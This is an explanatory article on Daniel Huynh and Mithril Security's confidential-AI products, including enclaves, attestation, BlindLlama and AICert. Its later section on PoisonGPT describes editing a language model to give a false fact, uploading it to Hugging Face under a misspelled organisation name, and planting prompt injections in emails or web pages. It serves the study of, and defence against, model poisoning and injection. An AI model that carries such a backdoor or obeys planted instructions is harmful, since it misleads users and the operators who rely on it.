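# Daniel Huynh, co-founder of Mithril Security: his career and his views on AI security

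## Education, Microsoft and the founding of Mithril Security

Daniel Huynh is a French engineer and entrepreneur who works on AI security and privacy. In April 2021 he co-founded Mithril Security, a Paris startup, and ran it as chief executive. The company wrote open-source software that lets people use an AI model without showing their data to whoever operates it. It became known for PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration that someone could pass off a tampered language model as a trusted one. In 2024 Huynh released LaVague, a framework for AI agents that operate websites. H Company, another Paris AI firm, later acquired Mithril.

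Huynh belongs to the 2016 class of École Polytechnique, a French engineering school, where he focused on applied mathematics and data science. He also took the data science for business degree that Polytechnique runs with the business school HEC Paris. His interest in privacy dates from 2019. That year, as he told OpenMined (2021), he noticed a Paris meetup organized by OpenMined, a nonprofit community that develops and teaches ways of using data without exposing it.

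Huynh took up the subject seriously in 2020, as an intern at Microsoft France under its chief technology officer. During the internship, he heard that a major health company had leaked data because someone had compromised one of its partners. The only account of the episode is his interview in AI Time Journal, *Building and Leading a Privacy-First Startup*. He does not name the company there, and he declines to blame the partner, saying that this can happen to anyone who shares data. The leak led him to ask whether an outside firm could do its work on data that it cannot see.

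Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can process them. Suppose a hospital wants an outside company's AI model to check a scan for tumors. The hospital encrypts the scan before sending it, and the company decrypts it on arrival. The company's administrators can then read the scan, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems. The company won't send its model to the hospital instead, because it wants to keep secret the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). At Microsoft, Huynh studied three ways to address this problem.

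### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital can send encrypted numbers to a company and keep the only secret key. The company adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers and sends back an encrypted answer, without learning what the numbers were.

Huynh taught the method in five articles that OpenMined published between September and November 2020. They cover CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, which suits machine learning because it handles real numbers and not just integers. His explanation of the core idea, in OpenMined's *CKKS explained, Part 3*, comes down to a few lines of arithmetic, and a toy version with single numbers shows why it works. (The real scheme uses large polynomials.)

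The hospital picks a secret, say 7, a random number, 12, and a small error, 1. It multiplies the random number by the secret, flips the sign, adds the error, and publishes the result with the random number as the pair (−83, 12). To encrypt a pixel of brightness 200, it adds 200 to the first entry and gets (117, 12). To decrypt, it multiplies the second entry by the secret and adds the first, which gives 84 + 117 = 201, the pixel plus the error. A second pixel, 50, becomes (−33, 12). The company can add the two pairs without knowing either pixel and return (84, 24). The hospital decrypts that to 168 + 84 = 252, while the true sum is 250. The company can also multiply a pair by 3, as it might to apply a model weight, which triples both the pixel and the error.

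The security depends on the error. Without it, anyone who collected enough published pairs could find the secret by solving a system of linear equations. Once the error is added, no one knows an efficient way to find the secret at full size, even with a quantum computer. The error also makes CKKS's answers approximate, and Huynh warned his readers that 2 plus 3 might come out as 4.99 or 5.01.

His simplified scheme leaves out the fresh randomness that real CKKS mixes into the public key for every message. Without it, anybody can take the public pair (−83, 12), subtract −83 from 117 and read the pixel. That's a fair shortcut in a tutorial, but code written from that article alone would not keep data secret.

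The first article in OpenMined's *CKKS explained* series covers packing, in which CKKS turns a list of numbers into one polynomial so that a single operation acts on every entry at once. Huynh's Python code multiplies the polynomials for [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, −2, 3, −4] and recovers [1, −4, 9, −16], up to rounding. Without packing, a scan with a million pixels would need a million separate encryptions.

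Neural networks are hard to run this way for two reasons. Multiplying encrypted numbers increases the error, and after too many multiplications in a row the message can't be recovered. The scheme also supports only addition, multiplication and shuffling the entries of a list, whereas neural networks rely on functions such as ReLU, which compares each number with zero. A programmer has to replace those functions with polynomials of low enough degree to stay within the limit on multiplications.

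In his own research at Microsoft, Huynh tried to get around these limits. *Cryptotree* (Huynh, 2020) adapts random forests to CKKS. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts a case by a series of threshold questions (is this person over 40?). CKKS cannot evaluate such questions, so Huynh borrowed an existing method for rewriting a forest as a small neural network: the first layer evaluates all the questions at once, the second determines which leaf of each tree the case has reached, and the third outputs that leaf's prediction. He then replaced the yes-or-no steps with polynomials and packed all the trees together, so that the slowest layer takes no more operations for many trees than for one.

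He tested this on census-style records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The encrypted version got 84.2% right, compared with 83.4% for the original forest and 81.9% for a simple linear model. It beat the original forest because its last layer had extra training. Encryption itself lowered the network's accuracy slightly, from 84.5% to 84.2%. One prediction took about 3 seconds on a modest Intel processor. Huynh compared this with CryptoNets, a 2016 system for running neural networks on encrypted images, which took 570 seconds to process a batch of 8,192.

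That comparison makes his method look somewhat better than it is. The tasks differ, and CryptoNets averages about 0.07 seconds per image when it processes a batch. Huynh anticipated this objection, arguing that batches rarely help in practice because a user wants one answer quickly and different users encrypt with different keys. The point about keys is right for a service with many separate customers, but weaker for a hospital, which could encrypt thousands of scans under its own key and wait ten minutes for all the results.

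Homomorphic encryption protects privacy best in the hospital's case, because only the hospital can read the scan or the result, the weights stay with the company, and nobody has to trust a chip. But *Cryptotree* works on tabular data, while analyzing a scan requires deep neural networks, which Huynh's paper describes as difficult to run under CKKS.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation hides data by splitting it among several computers. Suppose the hospital wants to hide the pixel value 200, and everyone agrees to count from 0 to 999 and then start again at 0. The hospital picks two random numbers, 417 and 655, and chooses a third, 128, so that the three add up to 1,200, which becomes 200 under this way of counting. It sends one number to each of three servers. Nobody can learn anything about the pixel value from only two of the numbers.

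The servers can do some calculations without communicating. To double the pixel, each server doubles its own share, and the new shares add up to 400. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the servers have to exchange messages, and they first add random masks to their values so that the messages reveal nothing. If the company wants to hide its weights from the other servers, it splits those up too, and the network then needs multiplications of this kind throughout.

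Only the hospital can read the scan, as long as the operators don't pool their shares. The hospital therefore has to find partners with no reason to collude, or run one of the servers itself. Most of the overhead is in network communication. In a table comparing the three techniques, Huynh's lecture slides, *privacy preserving ML*, list homomorphic encryption as limited by computing power and multi-party computation as limited by communication.

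### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner and administrators cannot read or alter. Processing data in an enclave is called confidential computing. Huynh studied Intel SGX, which encrypts the enclave's memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. According to Mithril Security's *What is Confidential Computing?*, even the operating system and the BIOS (the software that starts the computer) cannot tamper with what runs inside the enclave.

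In OpenMined's *Confidential computing explained. Part 1*, Huynh illustrates confidential computing with a family ring that needs resizing. A jeweler would have to open the ring's locked box and handle the ring. A magician could instead put a magic hat over the locked box, and the hat would resize the ring without the magician ever seeing it.

The hospital may worry that the company isn't using a real enclave. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement that lets an outsider check which code a machine is running. As Huynh described the process in OpenMined's *Confidential Computing Explained. Part 2*, the company loads its code into the enclave, and the processor produces a report containing a hash of that code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes). The processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that Intel built into the chip. The hospital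 checks with Intel that the signature is genuine, then sends the scan, encrypted so that only the enclave can open it.

The model runs on decrypted data inside the enclave, so this approach is fast and works with any kind of neural network. The hospital can read the result, but the company can't read the scan or the result. The company also doesn't have to share its weights.

The guarantee is narrower than Huynh's hat analogy suggests. He wrote that the hat's label tells the customer exactly what the hat will do, but a hash only identifies a program. The hospital still needs to inspect the source code, or trust someone who has, and confirm that it matches the hash. It also has to trust Intel. Huynh acknowledges the weaker protection in his slides, where a comparison table lists "cryptographic security" for the other two techniques but not for enclaves, and notes "known attacks" on enclaves.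 These include side channels, in which an attacker watches how a program behaves instead of reading its memory. His reading list included Microsoft research on extracting JPG images this way, by tracking which pages of memory a program requests.

### The case for enclaves in 2021 and since

Huynh chose enclaves anyway, mainly for speed. HackerNoon's *Daniel Quoc Dung Huynh, An Entrepreneur Advocating for Open-Source Privacy-Friendly AI*, a promotional profile from November 2022, puts the slowdown from enclaves at "often around 20%". The alternatives he had seen at Microsoft were often thousands of times slower, hard to use, and barely able to run an interesting model. If the company's model normally takes one second per scan, it would take 1.2 seconds in an enclave and at least half an hour with an alternative that slow.

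The 20% figure is somewhat doubtful, because the profile cites no test for it and Huynh told AI Time Journal that Mithril's server ran MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, at half its normal speed. But even if enclaves double the running time, they are still roughly a thousand times faster than the alternative, so the choice is the same with either figure.

The reasoning has held up better than the "thousands" figure, which describes what an intern found in 2020 in a fast-moving field. According to Huynh's slides, the first fully homomorphic scheme, from 2009, made calculations 100 trillion times slower, and researchers had improved on that two-million-fold by 2013. More recent work suggests that difficulties persist but doesn't give a new figure. *A Practical Exercise in Adapting SIFT Using FHE Primitives* (2024) reports an attempt to run a common image-processing algorithm on encrypted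 pictures. The researchers had to put off comparisons to avoid performing them on encrypted data, where they take much more computation, and found that the standard software tools often fell short for complex algorithms. CKKS still attracts interest, and Kun (2026) began a new from-scratch course on it in April 2026 in *CKKS polynomials the canonical embedding and encoding*. The 2022 ratio therefore explains a decision made at the time, but it isn't a reliable measure of encrypted computation today.

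Huynh founded Mithril Security with Raphaël Millet and Mehdi Bessaa in April 2021, around the time his writing shifted from CKKS to enclaves. OpenMined's *Daniel Huynh* page dates his last article on CKKS to November 19, 2020 and his first on enclaves to April 27, 2021.

Millet, a friend, became chief operating officer. He knew the problem from the customer's side, having worked as a consultant helping banks adopt AI services. Huynh writes in *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI* that Millet struggled even to evaluate outside software without either weakening a bank's security or paying heavily to install everything in-house. When Huynh explained what he had studied at Microsoft, Millet immediately saw the use for it. Bessaa, who had worked with Huynh before, joined a little later as chief technology officer, with the engineering skills to turn the idea into a product. Because of Covid,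 the three started the company entirely remotely. They began developing BlindAI, a server for running AI models inside Intel's enclaves.

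## Confidential AI: what Mithril Security built and why it kept changing course

Huynh argues that confidential AI (running a model so that whoever operates it cannot read the data sent to it) would open AI to firms that now go without it. In his account, these firms hold data that they can't risk exposing, and an outside AI service can read whatever its customers send. They could run a model in-house instead, which is safe but costly. Mithril built six products on this argument in about two years, and dropped or replaced four of them.

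### Testing the argument

The first premise is true of some firms, but Huynh overstated it. He said in a statement in Help Net Security's *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI* that many medical, banking, legal and research organizations "cannot use these tools". Yet he also wrote in *Introducing BlindChat, an open-source and privacy-by-design Conversational AI fully in-browser* (2023) that companies could run an open model themselves or buy a private deployment such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. Many of these firms could therefore use AI, but with extra cost and work.

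Huynh pointed out, though, that an in-house model takes up engineers' time, and that staff without technical skills can no longer pick up an outside tool on their own. The "in-house" setups he had in mind mostly run on a private section of a rented cloud, so a firm that chooses one already trusts the cloud company with its data.

The second premise is literally true, because an ordinary AI service has to decrypt a request to answer it. Huynh worried about what would happen if the provider then trained on its customers' data, and he published an experiment on this, *StarCoder Memorization Experiment Highlights Privacy Risks of Fine-Tuning On Code*. StarCoder is an open model that writes code, trained on a public collection called The Stack. Huynh took 1,536 samples from The Stack, gave the model only the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of each, and had it continue by always picking the most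 likely next token. He compared each result with the original using BLEU, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, and counted any score above 0.75 as memorized. By that measure, the model had memorized 7.6% of the samples, or about 117, though Huynh's summary gives the figure as "at least 8%".

Huynh doesn't describe a control test on code that StarCoder had never seen. Some of the 117 may be standard text, such as a license notice, that any good model could complete. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models mostly memorize frequent and predictable snippets, which a company's secret algorithm is not. It also found that memorization increases with model size and consolidates during fine-tuning, which supports Huynh's concern. But his samples came from StarCoder's original training data, so he didn't test the fine-tuning that his title mentions.

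He also cited Samsung, where an engineer had sent proprietary code to ChatGPT. Huynh said the model memorized the code and another user extracted it. He gave no evidence for either claim, and the well-known news reports from 2023 described only employees pasting code into ChatGPT.

Memorization is a risk only for customers whose provider trains on their data, and a contract can forbid that training. Enclaves help protect against things a contract can't prevent, such as a dishonest administrator or a break-in. Mithril had to find out whether customers would pay for that extra protection.

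Jonathan Mortensen, chief executive of the startup Confident Security, offers one argument that they would. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Confident Security exits stealth with $4.2M to deliver confidential AI* (2025), he cited a ruling that OpenAI had to retain data its users had deleted. A court order can force a provider to break a promise to delete data, but a provider that never had readable data has little to hand over. Mortensen's company also makes a contractual promise by accepting unlimited liability for breaches, which he says it can afford because it can't decrypt what customers send. Proof and contracts may therefore work best together.

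Mithril Security's own documentation, *Welcome to BlindLlama!*, describes the product's security, privacy and control as virtually the same as those of Azure OpenAI. A bank that already kept its records with Microsoft could therefore get similar protection from Microsoft, probably under a contract it had already negotiated. The last step of Huynh's argument was the weakest, because firms that wanted private AI didn't necessarily need a startup to provide it.

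### BlindAI and the Quarkslab audit

Mithril released the code of BlindAI, its server for Intel SGX enclaves, in early 2022. In *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust*, Huynh explained that the team chose the programming language Rust because it prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. They also chose a small engine for running models because the customer has to trust every line of code inside an enclave.

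On an Intel server processor, BlindAI took 28 milliseconds to judge the sentiment of a text with DistilBERT, 47 to recognize a face and 617 to transcribe speech. That was fast enough for many uses. Huynh's article doesn't show how much the enclave slowed the models, because it gives no times for running them outside one.

Models grew too large to run quickly on ordinary processors. In *Our Roadmap at Mithril Security*, Huynh expected to need Nvidia's upcoming H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with enclave support, to train models, but thought ordinary processors were good enough to run them. That was reasonable for DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights. Llama 2 70B, which Mithril wanted to serve in 2023, has about a thousand times as many and needs GPUs to run at a useful speed. SGX doesn't cover GPUs, and Nvidia didn't begin a private preview of the H100's confidential mode until July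 2023.

The French security firm Quarkslab spent 40 days reviewing BlindAI between January and March 2023, before Mithril moved on from it. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) report one low-severity vulnerability and seven weaknesses that they considered informational. The vulnerability let someone overload the server's memory by sending it many models. They concluded that they had found "nothing critical or exploitable in the end".

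Mithril's descriptions of this result became less accurate over time. Its technical reply, *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023), listed the low-severity vulnerability and explained the fix, which was to let only administrators upload models. In *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab*, Corentin Lauverjat, Mithril's head of security, announced "no major issues or vulnerabilities". Millet later wrote in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that the audit "found no vulnerabilities", which is false.

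The error is minor, because the flaw could crash the server but not expose anyone's data. A more important omission is that Quarkslab didn't audit the client, the program on the customer's side. Goudarzi and colleagues warned that Mithril should harden it too, since attackers could easily use it as a way in. The client checks the attestation, so if it accepts a fake enclave, the security of the real one doesn't matter. Mithril knew about this kind of failure, having reported a critical attestation bypass in Apache Teaclave, the project whose toolkit BlindAI first used. That bypass let an attacker sit between a customer and the enclave.

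Mithril also cited Quarkslab's audit when promoting BlindChat, as evidence that its "Confidential AI stack" had passed review. But Quarkslab had examined an early version of BlindAI, and BlindChat's servers used a different design.

### BastionAI and BastionLab

Mithril's second product, BastionAI, was for training models, while BlindAI ran models that had already been trained. Suppose two hospitals want to train a model on their combined patient records without showing each other the records. BastionAI would put both datasets in one enclave and train the model there. The usual method is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them. In *Introducing BastionAI, an Open-Source Privacy-Friendly AI Training Framework in Rust*, Huynh objected that federated learning requires every hospital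 to have its own training hardware, that sending the changes back and forth is slow, and that the changes can leak information about patients. In Mithril's tests on an image model, BastionAI was usually two to three times as fast as federated learning across two machines.

Users told Mithril that they wanted to explore data as well as train models on it, so the company added BastionLab. Huynh's *Introducing BastionLab* demonstrates it on the Titanic's passenger list. The data owner requires every answer to combine data from at least 10 people. An analyst who asks for survival rates by ticket class gets them (63% in first class, 47% in second and 24% in third). If the analyst asks for the first five rows, BastionLab holds the request until the owner approves it.

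That rule alone doesn't protect individuals. Suppose an analyst learns that the average age of 11 patients is 40, then asks about the same group without one of them and gets 39. Both answers are allowed under the rule, but the ages add up to 440 and 390, so the missing patient is 50. The standard defense is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to each answer that one person's record barely affects it.

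BastionAI had differential privacy for training, but BastionLab launched without it for queries. Huynh later said that adding it was very complex because it meant rewriting every operation an analyst might use, and that few organizations were ready to share data with outsiders anyway. Mithril had stopped supporting BastionLab by September 2023.

### BlindBox

Mithril returned to running AI models with BlindBox, which it announced in 2023. Developers had found BlindAI restrictive because it accepted only models in the ONNX file format, so code that prepared the data or tidied up the result had to be handled separately. BlindBox could take almost any existing application, cut off its network access so it couldn't send data out, and run it on Microsoft's cloud using AMD's SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, whereas SGX protects a single program. This makes SEV-SNP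 much easier to use, but the customer has to trust more code.

BlindBox found some customers. Huynh's *Announcing Blindbox, a Secure Infrastructure Tooling to Deploy LLMs* includes testimonials from Avian, which used BlindBox to help investigators search documents, and from Tramscribe, which wanted to turn British doctors' voice notes into completed forms. But large language models needed a GPU with enclave support, and Mithril still couldn't buy one. Within months the company was directing readers to BlindLlama.

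### One prompt through BlindLlama

BlindLlama made up for the missing hardware by using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip, or a virtual version of one, that records what software a machine has loaded and signs the record. The large cloud companies all offer virtual TPMs, which work with any GPU and don't slow it down.

Suppose a doctor wants BlindLlama to summarize a patient's letter. Mithril set out the process in *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* and in Huynh's *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability*:

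1. When the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and operating system. BlindLlama adds hashes of its own code, the model weights and the server's TLS certificate, which identifies the server on an encrypted connection.
2. The doctor's client requests a proof file. It contains the TPM's record, signed with a key that never leaves the TPM, and certificates from the cloud company showing that the key is genuine.
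3. The client checks the key and the signature, then compares the hashes with those it expects from the published code. If one differs, it stops, and the letter never leaves the doctor's computer.
4. The client checks that the certificate in the TPM's record is the one on its current connection. Otherwise an impostor could forward the proof from a genuine server and collect the letter.
5. The client encrypts the letter and sends it. An isolated program on the server decrypts it and runs Llama 2, and the summary comes back over the same connection.

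Mithril's staff couldn't read the letter in step 5 because Mithril had removed remote login and logs from the server. Microsoft still could, because a virtual TPM doesn't encrypt memory, and the company that owns the machine can copy the memory while the model is running. In *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI*, Millet therefore recommended this design only to customers who trust their cloud provider. Mithril called it an enclave, although a true enclave keeps out even the machine's owner.

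Many customers could accept that trade, since a firm with its own model on Azure already trusts Microsoft. The bigger problem was that the first version couldn't do steps 2 to 4. Mithril launched it in 2023 without working attestation and warned users not to send confidential information yet. It planned to add attestation in October and have a version ready for audit in December. Microsoft also hadn't endorsed the TPM's key at first, so the client couldn't independently verify that the key was genuine.

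OpenAI funded a second version with a grant, and this one did include the checks. Mithril calls it a prototype in its project notes, which appear in Ecosyste.ms' *mithril-security/blindllama-v2*. In the notes, Mithril promises that only the model's answer leaves the server, but the firewall rules also let through DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Hackers often use these queries to smuggle data out. BlindLlama's code is open, so a user could check that it doesn't do this, but attestation alone wouldn't show whether it does.

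### BlindChat

Mithril built BlindLlama for developers and BlindChat, a chatbot modeled on ChatGPT, for everyone else. The first version of BlindChat, from September 2023, ran a small model with 783 million weights in the user's browser. This is the simplest solution to the privacy problem, because the data never leave the user's device and the user doesn't need attestation. According to Millet's *BlindChat*, the chatbot gained over 1,000 users in its first weeks. But it was slow, and 30% of users tried it on phones, most of which couldn't run it.

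In November 2023 Mithril launched a version of BlindChat that sent prompts to Llama 2 70B on BlindLlama's servers. Mithril couldn't yet prove what those servers were running, so Huynh wrote in *Our Roadmap for Privacy-First Conversational AI* that users would have to rely on Mithril's privacy policy until attestation was ready. He thought that was still better than most AI companies' policies, which were complicated and often allowed training on users' data. But it was the kind of promise Mithril had set out to replace. Millet described BlindChat as a showcase and kept it free until at least January 2024, so its popularity is no evidence that people would pay for it.

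### Staff and funding

Mithril had a small staff for the number of products it built. In early 2022, Huynh wrote in *This Is Mithril Security* that the company had grown from 2 people to 18, with offices at Station F, a startup campus in Paris, and support from the Berkeley SkyDeck accelerator in California. HackerNoon put the staff at 15 that November. When Huynh introduced the team again in late 2023, he named seven people.

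Sources disagree about the size and date of the company's first investment, a pre-seed round. HackerNoon gives $1.4 million, and Huynh dates the round to 2022. Help Net Security reports €1.2 million, led by the French funds CyberImpact and Polytechnique Venture and the Japanese fund ITFarm, and says Berkeley's incubator also invested. SPEEDA Edge's *Mithril Security* dates that sum to May 2023. These are probably the same round, raised in 2022 and announced the next spring, because HackerNoon had already reported the investment in November 2022. SPEEDA Edge lists total funding of $2.6 million, exactly twice its figure for the round, so it may have counted the round twice.

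The OpenAI grant was probably much smaller. OpenAI offered money or credits in steps of $10,000 from a $1 million fund, and didn't disclose Mithril's share. The grant was still a sign of respect for the work. The program had over 600 applications, and OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) highlights Mithril's proof of concept among a handful of selected projects.

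### Attacks on enclaves

The main technical objection to Huynh's approach is that attackers can break enclaves. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that place a cheap device between a computer's processor and its memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and British universities, used about $50 of parts to redirect memory accesses, which exposed data in SGX enclaves and defeated SEV-SNP's attestation. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, relied on SGX on servers always encrypting the same value at the same address in the same way. By watching for repeated patterns, the researchers recovered the key a machine uses to sign its attestations. TEE.fail extended this to newer memory and to Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves, and the stolen keys also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

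Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That's a fair description, but it leaves customers with less protection than Mithril advertised. Huynh had listed the cloud provider among the parties BlindAI would keep out, and cloud providers have physical access to their own machines.

A stolen signing key also does more damage than one compromised machine, because whoever has it can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. When researchers extracted keys from older Intel chips, Mithril Security reassured readers that those keys were encrypted and unusable, but the key extracted in the WireTap attack was usable.

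Huynh's central promise, that the AI company can't read its customers' data, holds up better against these attacks, because a startup that rents servers can't attach anything to their memory. But it could buy its own server, extract the key and fake an enclave, so the client also needs to check that the machine belongs to a known data center. BlindLlama's design includes a version of that check, since the cloud company has to certify the TPM's key. The attacks also do little to weaken BlindLlama's claims, which never included protecting data from the cloud company.

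### Later adoption

Several large companies have since adopted confidential AI. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which lets an iPhone send AI requests only to servers whose software it can verify. Millet compared Mithril's goal to Apple's system. In 2025 Meta introduced a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google launched Private AI Compute. Anthropic has published design principles for running models this way.

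The hardware Mithril was waiting for has also arrived. Millet put the H100's slowdown in confidential mode at usually under 5%, and *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found the delay negligible for a chatbot running a model with about 32 billion weights. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown on its newer chips with a model more than ten times that size. Huynh was right in 2021 that enclaves would become fast enough for serious AI. But the faster hardware came from chipmakers and is available to any cloud company, so it also removed the need for Mithril's workaround.

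Apple, Meta and Google include the protection in products that people already use, so their adoption is only weak evidence that a bank or hospital would buy it separately. Even so, Confident Security raised $4.2 million from investors in July 2025 to sell confidential AI to biotech, legal, financial and defense customers.

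## Proving where a model comes from: PoisonGPT, AICert and AI governance tools

Confidential AI protects a customer's data, but someone may have tampered with the model itself or trained it on data that taught it to misbehave. In 2023 Huynh began arguing that users should be able to check a model's provenance, the record of which data and code produced its weights.

Suppose a school downloads a free model for a chatbot that will teach history. The school could use the publisher's signature to check who released the file and whether anyone has changed it since. A safety test would show how the model answered a particular set of questions. The school could learn what data the publisher used from a provenance record, but not from the signature or the test. It would still have to judge whether those data were any good.

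### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 Huynh and his co-author Jade Hardouin set out to show that a tampered model could reach users unnoticed. They took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one answer with a published technique for editing single facts. Asked who first landed on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models, under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". *PoisonGPT* reports that the altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a safety benchmark, was within 0.1% of the original's.

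That score is weak evidence. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognize toxic statements about minority groups, so the result would probably have been much the same if they had corrupted a hundred historical facts. A history quiz with a question about Apollo 11 would have caught the change. Their better argument is that an attacker needs to change only one fact, and a tester can't ask about them all. But they didn't try a broad test of factual knowledge. In *Attacks on AI Models*, Huynh and Hardouin later claimed that no benchmark could detect this kind of poisoning, which went well beyond what they had found.

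The impersonation was also easy to avoid. They concede in their article that it relied on user error, and that only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models to Hugging Face under that name.

Hugging Face disabled the model for violating its terms of service, after more than 40 downloads. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the project a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt", since Mithril's article advertised a product that would solve the problem. The model's page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but didn't mention the false answer. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, also described Mithril's framing as advertising, but agreed that provenance is a key issue and that current ways of examining models can miss critical behavior.

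Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the false answer and wanted to study it. If he is right, the model did little harm, but the experiment also didn't fool many people. He had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload without mentioning it, and said that more coordination could have been useful.

Other cases are better evidence of the danger. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who imitated well-known organizations on Hugging Face, and researchers who found over a hundred instances of malware there. Other researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site. An attacker with a stolen token could upload a model under the victim's real name instead of a misspelled one.

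Huynh and Hardouin considered poisoning more dangerous than prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. In their example of a bank's chatbot, a poisoned model could direct every customer's savings to a fraudster, whereas a customer who tricked the chatbot would affect only their own session. They acknowledged that this ranking assumes the chatbot takes no actions. It also assumes the chatbot reads only what the customer types. If it also reads emails or web pages, an outsider can plant instructions there and reach other people's sessions.

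### The argument for certifying models with hardware

In *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, Huynh and Hardouin start from the premise that a model is a long list of numbers, and that you can't tell from the numbers where they came from. This is slightly too strong, because Huynh had recovered pieces of a model's training data from the model itself in his StarCoder experiment. But such an experiment can't rule out that the model was also trained on other data that left no visible trace.

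Huynh and Hardouin argue that publishing the data and code doesn't prove where a model came from, because a skeptic who repeats the training will almost never get the same weights. Training begins from random numbers, and GPUs add numbers in an unpredictable order, which changes the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences grow over a long training run. Repeating the training is also expensive, and they put the cost for Meta's Llama 65B at $5 million. They conclude that even an honest developer can't prove where a model came from, and that nobody can disprove a false claim about its origin.

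Their own article gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. It describes a method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in which the developer saves copies of the model during training. A verifier retrains a few short stretches between copies and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones, though not necessarily identical. The verifier can also check whether the model has partly memorized a random sample of the data the developer claims to have used.

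This method can expose a large lie about the training data but may miss a small addition, which could be enough for an attacker to plant one false answer. It also requires the developer to show the verifier the whole dataset. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that cryptographic proofs can keep the data secret, but that none has yet worked at the scale of large models. Hardware certification therefore has an advantage over the alternatives, though a smaller one than Huynh claimed.

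Huynh and Hardouin compared this kind of certification to government inspection of each stage of sausage production. A security chip would monitor the training and certify which data and code went into it. Someone would still have to read the data and code, so Huynh and Hardouin wanted developers to publish both. They expected a community to examine them more thoroughly than a single auditor would. For secret data, they would accept a trusted auditor such as a regulator.

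Their faith in community review seems too optimistic. Publication lets people look for problems but doesn't mean anyone will. In *Attacks on AI Models*, they cite the open-source software library Log4j as an example of a supply-chain failure. Its flaw went unnoticed for years.

### How AICert works

AICert was Mithril's tool for certifying models. It uses a TPM, as BlindLlama does, but to record a training run instead of a running service. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the process:

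1. The developer supplies the data and training settings, and AICert rents a machine from a cloud company. As the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of its software.
2. AICert adds hashes of the training inputs and of its server's certificate.
3. AICert fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training program.
4. AICert adds a hash of the finished weights.
5. The cloud company's TPM signs the whole record, and AICert turns it into a certificate.
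6. A user checks the signature and the software hashes, as BlindLlama's client does, and can then compare the other hashes with those of the published data and weights.

Nobody can edit the record, because a TPM never overwrites an entry. It joins each new hash to the previous value and hashes the result, so the final value depends on every step and the order of the steps.

The user has to trust AICert's own code and the cloud company, but doesn't have to take the developer's word for which data the model was trained on. The benefit is greatest when the developer and the cloud company are independent of each other, because if Microsoft trained a model on its own cloud, it would be vouching for itself.

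### What a certificate proves

If a supplier fine-tuned a chatbot for the school on 10,000 history questions, and one of the answers said that Gagarin landed on the moon, AICert would still issue a valid certificate. It would also do so if the supplier had started from PoisonGPT, because AICert covers only the fine-tuning, not the original model's training.

Mithril was inconsistent about this limit. In 2023 Huynh wrote that AICert could prove that a model had no backdoor (hidden bad behavior), and that the company had tested this by subtly backdooring some models, but he gave no results. In 2024 Millet wrote that AICert only logs the process and doesn't audit anything. That July, *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) said both that a verifier could attest that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors and that the project had yet to address how to detect poisoned models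 and datasets.

Millet's description is the accurate one. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* also says that AICert is "not a silver bullet" and that users must inspect the code and data themselves. Inspection may not be enough either, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned. Mithril Security's product page, *AICert*, promised that developers could prove the absence of copyrighted or biased data, but a certificate can support that claim only after somebody has searched the data for such material.

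AICert is more useful for tracing damage afterwards. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, certificates would show which models were fine-tuned on it.

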